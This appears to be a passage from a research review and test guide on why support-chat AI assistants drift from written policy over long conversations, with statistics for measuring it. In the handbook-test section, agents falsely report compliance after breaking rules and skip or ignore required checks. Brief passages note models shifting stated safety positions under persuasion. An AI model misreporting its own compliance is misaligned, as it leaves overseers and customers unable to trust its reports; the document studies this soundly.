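The conflict lowered results far more than the extra turns did. Results fell sharply even in a single turn when there was a conflict, while a longer conversation without one made little difference to three of the four models.

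Liu and colleagues conclude that conflicts become harder to handle over several turns, and the specially trained Llama model's results support this. That model did worst when users contradicted the system prompt both earlier in the conversation and in the latest message. The ordinary Llama model, however, did better over several turns than in one. The test includes conversations in which only an earlier message contradicts the system prompt, which may explain the difference.

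The assistant's earlier replies also contributed. Adherence improved when the researchers replaced those replies with a neutral sentence, and improved further when they substituted replies that had obeyed the system prompt. This fits Gamage's suggestion that models copy their own earlier replies.

These were small open models, but larger ones did no better. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all scored between 12 and 13 per cent on a related measure. The more important difference is between a request and a claim. An assistant can easily write in lower case when a user asks for it, but a customer who says the period is 30 days is wrong about a fact. A model might follow the request and still correct the claim.

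### Documents that disagree

A long chat can collect several versions of the same policy. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies how models handle conflicting documents that arrive at different points in a conversation. In each of six scenarios on topics such as health and finance, the software fetched five documents per turn, some with misleading claims, and kept them all in the context. The model had to reconcile the evidence in response to the third question and say what to do in response to the fourth.

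Models often acknowledged the conflict and then gave a dangerous recommendation. A typical reply began, "I note the conflicting evidence; however, I recommend". Human annotators labelled 450 pairs of replies. Each of the four main models gave dangerous recommendations about as often when it acknowledged the conflict as when it didn't, with a difference of at most around 2 percentage points.

The study's other figures are only a rough guide, because they come mainly from automated judges that agreed poorly with people and overestimated the danger by a factor of two to four. In one of these figures, the model gave words such as "however" and "conflicting" two to four times as much relative attention in dangerous replies as in safe ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models had failed because later text drew attention away from the conflict.

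In the shop's case, the assistant might write, "I can see two different periods, but you have 14 days." The warning is better than nothing, because it might lead the customer to check. The answer would still fail in a policy swap, so a team shouldn't give credit for noticing the conflict.

*Context Window Experiments*, a post on AWS re:Post, Amazon's community site for cloud developers, describes a test in which a model received two documents about a refund limit. The 2023 document set the limit at $25,000, and the 2025 document explicitly replaced it with $50,000. The model mentioned both figures but couldn't reliably say which was current. This is small-scale evidence from one author, who used an unnamed model and made about 100 calls for five tests.

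When the model had only the old document, none of its answers were correct and none showed any doubt, but this is a search failure rather than drift. In another test by the same author, the model followed a rule to use exactly three bullet points at every length up to 80,000 tokens. A single conflicting document, however, was enough to produce wrong refund answers.

### General knowledge as a rival

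When a document is the only source in the context, models usually follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so between 94 and 100 per cent of the time. In the RAG-Stress experiment, by contrast, the strongest models adopted an edited document's answer in only about a fifth of cases. One possible reason is that RAG-Stress changed a single statement in a longer document, and the rest of the document may still have supported the original answer.

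The type of question also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict between a document and a model's knowledge substantially harms performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but has little effect on tasks that need hardly any. Reading "23 days" off a page needs hardly any. Deciding whether a lamp with a cracked shade counts as "faulty" requires some knowledge of lamps and of how shops use the word, so the model's general knowledge is more likely to interfere.

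Unrelated conversation could even make the assistant less likely to give an answer it learned in training. *Three Regimes* cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models were given a passage of text and, in over 60 per cent of cases, disregarded answers they had learned in training, whether or not the passage was relevant. If the same happened in support chats, talk about a house move would make the assistant less likely to answer "the usual 30 days". It would not necessarily make "23 days" more likely, since the assistant might say that it doesn't know.

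### Conversation and reading that shift opinions

The competing statements described so far each supply a specific wrong answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a long context can also change a model's answers in less specific ways. They asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again.

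After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading up to 80,000 words by authors with a political leaning, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. When the models did their own web research, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in the context, the changes were smaller still.

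More text did not always produce more change. Under persuasion, the models' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing. When the models read conservative books, the shift grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive books it usually happened early or not at all.

The researchers also deleted the sentences most relevant to each question. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases before the deletions and in 83 to 90 per cent after up to 200 sentences were deleted. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent, but with three texts and ten questions, that drop was only three answers. Grok's result suggests that the general slant of a text can change a model's answer even when no single sentence states the new position.

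Little of this applies to a returns period, because the models had no official text to consult and the questions had no correct answer. The texts were also about politics, so they were related to the political questions that followed. The closest risk for a shop is with questions that call for judgement. After reading forty messages about heartless retailers, an assistant might be more likely to promise an exception, even if it still quotes the 23 days correctly.

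### Does filler strengthen a rival or weaken the policy?

Suppose the customer says early on that the period is 30 days, and the assistant accepts this more often after sixty exchanges than after two. The unrelated conversation might have made the customer's claim more persuasive or the policy less influential.

The attention formula suggests that unrelated text should weaken the policy and the customer's claim equally. In an invented example, the policy contributes 20,000 to the sum and the claim contributes 10,000, which gives them 67 and 33 per cent of the attention. Filler that contributes another 30,000 halves both shares, but the policy still has twice as much as the claim. General knowledge is not in the context, so filler does not dilute it, and simple dilution would favour it over both.

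In Liu's experiments with secret codes, one model kept working after much of its attention had shifted away from the right sentence, then failed abruptly when attention on that sentence fell below about 35 per cent. A policy could therefore lose influence for many exchanges before any answer changed.

To tell the explanations apart, a team would need to keep one rival claim fixed, add neutral conversation, and compare the results with chats that contain no claim (the later section on testing describes the design). If the follow rate falls just as much without the claim, the neutral conversation is weakening the policy's effect. If it falls only with the claim, the result is ambiguous, because the assistant may still follow a weakened policy when the chat contains no rival claim. It would help to also run chats with the policy removed. If the assistant repeats the customer's "30 days" more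 often in the longer of these chats, the neutral conversation is strengthening the claim's effect.

No study here includes that full comparison for a policy text. Liu has the most detailed evidence on rivals. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one rival code cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of what it was with no surrounding text, two cut it to about a tenth, and six or more cut it to about 3 per cent. But the number of rivals grew with the length of the text, from an average of under one at 512 tokens to about 50 at 32,768, so the experiment can't show how neutral text changes the effect of a single rival.

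*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) has the same problem, because its misleading conversations contained more misleading statements as they got longer. The study put 999 yes/no questions to three small models after up to 20 turns of neutral, related or misleading conversation. Only Qwen2.5 became less accurate as the misleading conversations got longer, and it also said "I don't know" less often. All three models became more accurate as conversations with neutral confirmations, such as agreeing on a procedure, got longer.

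*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) comes closer to testing how filler affects an earlier false claim. It asked models about images, gave them one persuasive false paragraph in the first round, and added only neutral paragraphs in the next three. Neutral paragraphs without the false one left accuracy near 100 per cent. The false paragraph caused a much larger drop, but this happened in the first round, before any neutral text followed, so the drop measures the strength of the claim rather than the effect of filler on it.

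The only direct evidence hints that unrelated text does not help a false claim replace the policy. When Ni attached a paragraph of everyday sentences about fog, tomatoes and soup to a bare false claim, the model's error rate fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, wherever the claim appeared. But one paragraph is much shorter than sixty exchanges, so the result may not hold in a long conversation.

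## Finding and using the policy in simulated support conversations

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the right text in the model's context and checked whether the model used it. An assistant that looks up its policies has to retrieve the text first. When the shop's customer asks, "So how long have I got?" after sixty exchanges, the returns page may not be in the context. The assistant could then answer "30 days" without having to favor another source over the policy.

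### Skipped, misdirected and lost lookups

If the model decides when to search, it may skip the search because it can already produce a plausible answer, which could have come from any rival source.

Researchers have measured skipped searches on other tasks. *SkillBrowser* (2026) tested agents that could search a library of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. On one set of questions, the model GLM-5.1 searched in only 34 per cent of its runs, although every search found the right skill. Fixed methods that searched every time never retrieved the right skill on those questions.

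Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a company post about a simulated banking test, describes a similar weakness in support agents. The weakest agents searched once at the start of a task and relied on those results, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer brought up something new. A weaker agent might look up parcel tracking in the first exchange and never look up returns when the customer asks about them. Sierra, which sells support agents, bases this on reading thousands of runs and doesn't report how often it happened.

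A search can also look for the wrong thing. If the shop's software builds the query from the whole conversation, sixty exchanges about a dishwasher could bring back a page on appliance repairs. Using only the latest message can leave out necessary context, as with "Is it too late to send it back?", which doesn't identify the item.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) separates errors in which an agent never found the evidence from errors in which it found the evidence but still answered wrongly. Five of the six agents tested never found the evidence in between 51.6 and 64.1 per cent of their errors. The researchers attribute these failures to the agents' queries, since all six used the same search model.

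*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the banking test, also found that retrieval depends on which model writes the queries. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57 per cent of the documents it needed, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28 per cent. These figures cover bad queries of every kind, so they don't show how many took their subject from earlier in the conversation, which is the error a long chat about a dishwasher would cause.

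Finally, an agent can find the policy but lose the search result later in the conversation. In the banking test, whenever a conversation outgrew the context window, the software deleted the oldest search results and left a note that the agent could search again. This was rare, even in tasks that needed many documents. It happened in 1 to 3 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, which searched the most, and never with the other models.

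Compaction is a more likely way for a shop to lose its policy, because companies may summarise old conversation to save money long before the window is full. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped constraints on its behaviour. In the shop's case, the dropped constraint could be the instruction to take policy answers from the returns page. (Trimming experiments on τ²-bench, a related customer service test, belong with the remedies in a later section.)

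### When the lookup brings back the wrong page

A failed lookup would do less harm if the assistant noticed and told the customer that it couldn't find the policy. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, starting from real questions that users had put to company search systems. In 227 cases, the documents supplied were on the right topic but did not contain enough to answer the question, as if a customer had asked about refunds and the assistant had only a page about exchanges.

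The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7 per cent of these cases. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6 per cent and made up an answer in the rest. Some cases included explicit instructions for handling missing information, but only two of the models declined significantly more often in those cases. This comparison is rough because the cases with and without instructions also differed in other ways.

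These were single questions with complicated formatting demands, so the rates may not apply to a plain question in a chat. They do suggest that a misdirected lookup will often end in a confident answer. A team that only reads transcripts would then see a normal reply about returns and no sign that the search had failed.

### Parloa's longer calls

The most direct published test of long support conversations found no significant decline in the larger of two models. In *The never-ending conversation*, Ostwald, Kamp and Vasan (2025) report experiments by Parloa, a company that sells support agents. They lengthened the conversations in Parloa's existing tests of customer service work, such as booking flights and handling returns, without changing the task.

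A language model played the customer in six styles, which lengthened the conversations by different amounts:

| Simulated customer in Parloa's study | Length compared with the standard customer |
|---|---:|
| Standard: short, factual replies | 1.0× |
| Verbose: hedges and restates | 1.8× |
| Gives one piece of information per turn | 2.0× |
| Asks one clarifying question before answering | 2.3× |
| Asks two clarifying questions before each answer | 2.6× |
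| Verbose, with two clarifying questions | 3.0× |

In one example, the agent asks for the departure city. The customer asks whether to give the city or the airport code, checks that "departure" means where the flight leaves from, and then answers "Berlin".

The researchers also padded the tool results with 0, 3 or 20 extra layers of irrelevant metadata, such as version numbers and timestamps. They ran every test on both GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and counted a run as successful if the agent completed the task, for example by booking the right flight.

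GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the six customer styles. A shorter companion piece, *What happens when calls never end?* (2025), puts that rate within 2 per cent of the baseline across hundreds of runs. GPT-4.1 mini did get worse, mainly with customers who kept asking clarifying questions, which Ostwald and colleagues report it often mistook for new instructions. Extra metadata made GPT-4.1 mini's results less consistent but had little effect on the average.

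The finding for GPT-4.1 rests on overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals, which can't rule out a modest decline. With 100 runs per style and an 80 per cent success rate, for instance, each interval would extend about 8 points in either direction, so a 5-point fall could easily go unnoticed.

Most of the text added in the longer conversations also stayed on the subject. A question about whether "departure city" means the airport, for example, is still about the flight, unlike the house move or the neighbour's dog. The metadata was closer to unrelated filler, although version numbers may be easier for a model to ignore than a story.

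An assistant can also complete a task without answering from the policy. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer on day 10 that the returns period is 30 days, then processes the return correctly. The return is valid under the 23-day policy, so the run would count as a success even though the answer was wrong.

Because GPT-4.1 is an older model, its stability is more encouraging for companies that use a current large model. But it did much worse in Dhara and Sheth's study when a question needed several passages. Parloa's result therefore applies to workflows in which the customer supplies the details and the agent can check them with tools. It is weaker evidence about how well a model combines several rules scattered through a long context.

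Ostwald and colleagues also measured each source's share of the tokens. In the runs with the most metadata, tool results made up 60 to 70 per cent, customers' messages 20 to 30 per cent and the agent's replies 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers had added much of the tool text themselves, so these shares don't describe an ordinary call, but they show how quickly bulky tool results can outgrow the customer's messages.

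### A bank with 698 documents

Shi and colleagues' banking test is much harder than Parloa's workflows. It uses an invented bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, covering its accounts, cards and internal procedures. The agent starts without any of these rules and has to search for them while talking with a simulated customer. It also has to discover some of its tools in the documents. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

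The rules also interact. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

A run succeeds if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should. To separate finding the documents from using them, Shi and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent received every document the task required. The table compares this version with each model's best result when it had to search:

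| Model in Shi and colleagues' test | Success with documents supplied | Success when searching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 39.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 36.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 33.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% |

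Giving Claude Opus 4.5 the documents raised its success rate by 15 percentage points, but even then it failed in about 60 per cent of runs. Perfect search would therefore have removed only about a fifth of its failures. For GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, it would have removed about a tenth.

The gap probably understates the problem with searching. Supplying the documents helps only in tasks that the agent can otherwise complete, so an agent that would both miss a document and misapply it fails in both versions. As models get better at applying rules, missing documents could account for more of the remaining failures. Some of the gap also comes from distraction, because an agent that searches has to read unneeded documents.

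Without any documents, agents' average success rate was about 2 per cent, and all of those successes came from two tasks that check whether agents invent missing information. General knowledge didn't help in this test because a model can't guess an invented bank's procedures the way it can guess "30 days" for a returns period.

Shi and colleagues also put all 698 documents into the system prompt of models with enough room. The best results were around 12 per cent, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 33 per cent when the same two models received only the necessary documents, which come to about 5,000 tokens in a typical task. The full set also contained the right text, but the other 190,000 tokens were similar rules about other products. As in the experiments with look-alike text, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of similarity, but it suggests that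 a company with hundreds of pages of policy shouldn't paste them all into the prompt.

The researchers used language models to explain the failed runs and sort them into groups. About 23 per cent of failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, for example, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. Another 14.5 per cent involved products whose rules interact, and 5 per cent involved the order of requests. In about 4 per cent, the agent believed a customer's claim, such as that the bank had approved all the disputes, without checking it. More than half of the failures fall outside these four groups.

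The low scores exaggerate the risk for a simple question about returns, which needs one document and no changes to a database. By Mittal's formula, if tasks take 9.5 steps and an agent gets each step right about 91 per cent of the time, it completes 40 per cent of them. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80 per cent on older versions of the test, which cover airlines, shops and telecoms. Agents in those versions work from a short rules document, three to five pages long according to Surge AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

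Scores on the banking test have roughly doubled since Shi and colleagues released it in March 2026. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4 per cent and made fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. Qwen3.8 Max currently leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5.

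These figures come from different set-ups, which can affect the score as much as the model does. In a press release, Pinecone, which sells search software, cites 46.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 on Sierra's leaderboard, 9 points above the figure in Sierra's post. Tablan and colleagues measured 24.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than any in the table above, when it used plain keyword search and medium reasoning.

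The leading models now score higher when they have to search for the documents than Claude Opus 4.5 did when it was given them. Artificial Analysis does not report scores for models given the documents, so the improvement could come from better searching, better use of the rules, or both.

Reliability across repeated attempts is lower than any of these scores. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, but Sierra reports that it succeeded in all four attempts on only 20.6 per cent. A support team that tests each question only once could easily overestimate how consistently its assistant answers correctly.

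### A different handbook for every task

*HANDBOOK.md* more closely resembles a policy swap. Domain experts wrote ten company handbooks by adapting real policies. For each of 65 tasks, the researchers then altered the rules that decide the outcome, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. An agent that relies on what such policies usually contain will fail wherever its handbook differs. Each handbook runs from 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens.

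The agent works on the task alone, with access to files, email and other office tools. A typical request is to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Programs check the results against about 13 criteria per task, including whether the agent avoided actions that the handbook forbids. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

The test covered 30 configurations of 20 models, each run four times on every task. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 came first with 36.2 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 23.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 21.9. Grok 4.3 came last with 0.8 per cent. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

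Many failed runs missed only one criterion. When the researchers allowed one miss per run, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9 to about 46 per cent. But the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval or a stopping condition. Similarly, a shop's assistant might find the order, print the label and send a polite confirmation, but wrongly accept a return on day 27.

The researchers read failed runs and describe four recurring errors:

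- **Obeying a request that the handbook doesn't permit.** The unauthorised dismissal described earlier is an example.
- **Making a check and ignoring the result.** One handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, then misidentified the analyst as the finance controller and cleared it.
- **Skipping a check and assuming that it passed.** Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a medical request to an insurer without opening the lab result, which was one day too old.
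- **Reporting compliance regardless.** Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often with references to the sections it had broken.

The last of these means that support teams cannot reliably tell whether the assistant used the returns page by asking it.

The researchers interpret the errors as a sign that the handbook acts as one more retrieved source, whose "influence decays with distance". That would be drift, but each task ran at only one length, so the experiment can't show whether the same agent would have obeyed the same rule in a shorter task. Surge AI's post about the test also lists details lost over long tasks as a recurring error. In its example, which is again the $7,500 expense, the agent confused two people in the middle of its own reasoning, and that could also happen in a short task.

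The altered rules don't fully identify the source of an answer either. Each version of a rule comes with its own task, unlike in a policy swap. An agent that passes has probably read its handbook, but a failure could mean it relied on general knowledge, misread the rule or made a mistake elsewhere in a long task.

### The missing experiment

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no study in which researchers asked a policy question after unrelated conversation and then checked which source the answer came from. The search may have missed a paper, and companies may have run such tests without publishing the results.

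The closest result is from *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 20 recent models the same tasks with different simulated users, including customer service cases governed by written policies. Gemini 3.8 scored highest on these cases with 94.2 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.7, GPT-6 Astra 82.7 and MiniMax M3 only 22.7. Recent models can therefore do well on policy-based support, but not all of them do. Deng and colleagues varied the customers' needs and manner, and scored whether the assistant handled the case correctly. They didn't add unrelated conversation before a fixed question, or edit the policy to see whether the assistant's answers changed.

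Other studies each lack one part of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues asked their questions without any prior conversation, Gamage's policy file contained only formatting rules, and Parloa did not check where the answers came from.

The missing comparison matters most for assistants that decide when to search. A long chat could lower such an assistant's follow rate by making it search less often, by making its queries worse, or by weakening the policy's effect on its answer after a successful search. Each cause needs a different fix, and a shop can't identify the cause from a single score for completed tasks.

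## How to test for the failure

A support team can run the missing experiment on its own assistant by repeating policy swaps after conversations of different lengths. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else the same, so that only conversation length can explain a lower follow rate in long chats.

### Writing the questions

The team first lists facts from the shop's policies, such as the returns period, the cost of return postage and the refund time. For each fact, it writes a customer's question and two versions of the policy with different, unusual values. In its guidance for campus chatbots, the University of Notre Dame suggests 50 to 100 questions in the users' own words, including vague and misspelled ones, and advises writing down what a correct answer contains before testing.

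Each rival source needs its own value too. In the 23-day example, the customer's claim and the usual period at other shops were both 30 days, so an answer of "30 days" could have come from either. A test could use these values instead:

| Possible source of the answer | Returns period |
|---|---:|
| Policy, first version | 23 days |
| Policy, second version | 41 days |
| Last year's returns page | 14 days |
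| The customer's claim | 37 days |
| General knowledge | usually 30 days |

The set should include some questions that the edit doesn't affect and some that the policy doesn't answer. Yan calls the second kind "no-info" questions in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, and distinguishes between inventing an answer, correctly saying that the information is missing, and saying that it is missing when it is there. A team should count the last error separately from wrong numbers, because it sends the customer to a human instead of misleading them.

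The team should also decide before testing what result would lead it to act, such as a drop of 5 percentage points. According to Notre Dame's guidance, people who set the threshold afterwards adjust it to fit their results.

### Building the conversations

The shop's own past chats are the best source of filler. The team can take passages about other subjects, remove personal details, and delete anything related to the test questions. It should then search the text for every planted value, both in digits and in words.

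Because a decline can happen early and then level off, one long conversation isn't enough. A basic test needs these conditions:

| Conversation before the question | Policy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Baseline |
| 10, 30 and 60 exchanges of filler | Present | Measure drift and when it starts |
| 60 exchanges about the customer's orders | Present | Separate length from subject |
| None, and 60 exchanges of filler | Removed | Expose guessing |

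The conversation about orders should be as long as the longest filler and never mention a returns period. If the follow rate falls by the same amount after both, length is the more likely cause. If it falls only after the filler, the change of subject may be the cause, or talking about orders may have prompted the assistant to look up the shop's policies.

When the team removes the policy, the assistant should say it can't find the answer. If it answers "30 days", it is guessing. The team can count these guesses to learn how often they happen and whether they are more common after a long chat. An answer of "23 days" or "41 days" would mean the planted value has leaked into the test from somewhere else.

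Longer chats usually have both more turns and more tokens, so the team needs some conversations that separate the two:

| Conversation | Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Few short exchanges | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Few long exchanges | 10 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Many short exchanges | 60 | 200 | 12,000 |

The test compares policy answers after three unrelated conversations. The first has 2,000 tokens, the second has 12,000 tokens in the same number of turns, and the third has 12,000 tokens in a different number of turns. If the assistant follows the official source equally often after both 12,000-token conversations but more often after the 2,000-token one, tokens matter more than turns.

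The team should measure length with the model's own token counter. Li and colleagues matched replies by word count, but when they checked them on one model, the token counts still differed substantially. In Gamage's experiment, the 20 neutral tool descriptions totaled about 2,800 more tokens than the cloud-computing descriptions they replaced.

### Scripted and live conversations

A scripted conversation gives every test the same history. In a live conversation, the assistant writes its own replies while a person or another model plays the customer. Live conversations are more realistic, but no two are the same, so a difference in follow rates could come from something the assistant happened to say.

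Test results can also depend on who wrote the assistant's side of a script. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user's requirements accumulated over several turns. When one model had passed a scenario and another had failed it, they gave one model the other's conversation and asked it only for the final reply. Models that had failed passed in 62.5 per cent of cases, and models that had passed failed in 60.4 per cent. When they gave models their own saved conversations instead, no result changed.

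The shop should have its own assistant reply to the unrelated messages once, save the whole conversation, and reuse it in every test condition. Replies written by hand could make the assistant look better than it is. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions in conversation, warns that a model can learn from the correct replies in a fixed history, which inflates its scores on later turns.

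Saved conversations may be good enough for most of the test. On 200 cases, Chen and colleagues measured a pass rate of 36.5 per cent in live conversations and 32.5 per cent when models wrote only the final reply to a saved conversation. But their conversations contained requirements rather than filler, so a shop should still run some live chats as a check. Live chats can reveal errors that saved ones miss, such as an assistant mentioning a returns period unprompted and repeating it later.

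A model that plays the customer may make those live chats too easy for the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the customer's role in an existing customer service test. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, and the support agent succeeded more often with them. Having staff play customers, or using customers' messages from real chats, avoids some of these problems.

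Deng and colleagues reduced the variation between live chats by saving the customer's opening question and the assistant's first reply, then starting most of their simulated customers from that point. A shop could do the same with its short and long conversations.

### Running a swap

For each question and each conversation, the team follows the same steps:

1. Load the first version of the policy into a test copy of the assistant, and check that a search returns it.
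2. Send the saved conversation through the software that customers use, including any compaction.
3. Ask the policy question, and let the assistant look things up as usual.
4. Save the exact text the model received, every lookup with its result, the reply, the model version and the settings.
5. Load the second version of the policy and repeat steps 2 to 4 with nothing else changed.

Sending the conversation straight to the model would skip step 2, so the test would miss any policy text that the company's software deletes or summarises. For the same reason, the log must contain the input the model received, which may differ from what the team meant to send. arc42's sample requirement lists similar records for each sampled answer, including the identifiers of retrieved documents and the search settings. The team should start logging before the first run. Gamage's results for individual rules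 are missing because that logging wasn't switched on.

The test should use the same settings customers get, including whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on medical advice that was partly harmful and then tested its behaviour on other subjects. With reasoning on, its behaviour barely changed until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied changes caused by training, not by long chats, but the result shows that a test with reasoning on can miss a problem that customers would see with reasoning off.

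In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question. Lowering it doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either, since the inconsistent reruns in Li and colleagues' replay study were all at a temperature of zero.

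To measure how much its results vary by chance, a team can run the no-filler condition twice and compare the two runs as if they were different conditions. Kaplan calls this a null test, and the difference should be close to zero. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. If the shop's two no-filler runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point drop after filler is weak evidence of drift.

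### Crossing filler with a rival claim

To see whether filler makes a rival claim more dangerous, the team needs all four combinations of no filler or long filler with no claim or a claim. In this invented example, the customer says that the shop allows 37 days. The table gives the error rate, meaning the share of swaps that don't follow the policy:

| | No claim | Customer claims 37 days |
|---|---:|---:|
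| **No filler** | 2% | 6% |
| **Long filler** | 5% | 21% |

Without the claim, filler adds 3 percentage points to the error rate. With the claim, it adds 15. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

interaction = (21 − 6) − (5 − 2) = 12 percentage points

If the separate effects of the filler and the claim had just added up, the error rate with both would have been 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 per cent. Testing each alone would have missed more than half of the problem.

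Part of the interaction depends on the scale. Without the claim, filler multiplies the error rate by 2.5. If it did the same with the claim, the rate would rise from 6 to 15 per cent, which is 6 points above the additive figure. The remaining 6 points are an excess on either scale. The additive figure is more useful to the shop because it corresponds to the number of customers who get a wrong answer.

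An interaction is also harder to measure than a single rate because it combines the uncertainty of all four rates. If the swaps are treated as independent, 200 per cell give a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 19 points around the 12-point interaction. With 50 per cell, the interval would extend about 15 points in either direction, so the interaction could easily be due to chance.

If the customer makes the claim before the filler, a longer chat puts both the claim and the policy further from the question. Placing the claim in the final message keeps it next to the question, however long the chat is. A team could test both positions but shouldn't mix them within one comparison.

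If most of the errors in the last cell are "37 days", the assistant is repeating the customer's claim. If they are "30 days", it is probably using general knowledge, and the claim may only have weakened its reliance on the policy. To test whether filler strengthens the claim's own influence, the team can remove the policy and rerun the two cells that contain the claim.

The main experiment tests each of 200 questions with two policy versions in four cells, which makes 1,600 replies, half of them after long conversations. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, the input would cost about $130, not counting lookups.

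### Comparing the same swaps

Suppose the team runs 200 swaps, each on a different policy fact, once without filler and once with it. The assistant follows the policy in 190 of them without filler and in 172 with it:

| | Follows with filler | Doesn't follow with filler |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Follows without filler** | 166 | 24 |
| **Doesn't follow without filler** | 6 | 4 |

The follow rate falls from 95 to 86 per cent. Because every question appears in both conditions, the team can compare each swap's result in one condition with its result in the other. Miller recommends this pairing because it removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

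McNemar's test uses only the 30 swaps whose results differed between conditions, because the 170 with the same result in both give no information about the direction of the change. If filler made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A set of 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 6 about once in 700 tries, so the exact p-value is about 0.001 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

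The p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop. For that, the team needs an interval:

standard error = √(24 + 6 − (24 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

95 per cent interval = 9 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about 4 to 14 percentage points

If the team had decided to act on a drop of at least 5 points, the result would be strong evidence of drift, but not quite enough to show that the drop was that large.

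An interval is just as important when the test shows no clear drop. If the assistant had followed the policy in 8 swaps only without filler and in 7 only with it, the drop would be half a point, with an interval from about −3 to 4. The team could conclude that a drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely, but not that its assistant doesn't drift.

### Repeated runs and zero failures

A small shop may not have 200 different policy facts. It could ask 20 questions ten times each, but those 200 runs would provide much less information than 200 different questions. If the assistant always misreads the rule on sale items, ten runs of that question produce ten failures with one cause. If every question gives the same result on all ten runs, the team effectively has only 20 observations.

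Rewording a question doesn't create an independent test. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions but treated each original question as one independent unit. The shop can do the same by averaging all runs of a question within each condition and comparing the averages. Miller found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error, so ignoring the relationship can make chance variation look like drift.

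Repeats are still useful for questions the assistant gets right only some of the time. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions, so adding new questions usually helps more.

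Zero failures in 300 independent swaps does not rule out a failure rate near 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a test of that size would still show no failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At a shop that answers 10,000 policy questions a month, that rate would mean 100 wrong answers a month.

### Scoring the answers

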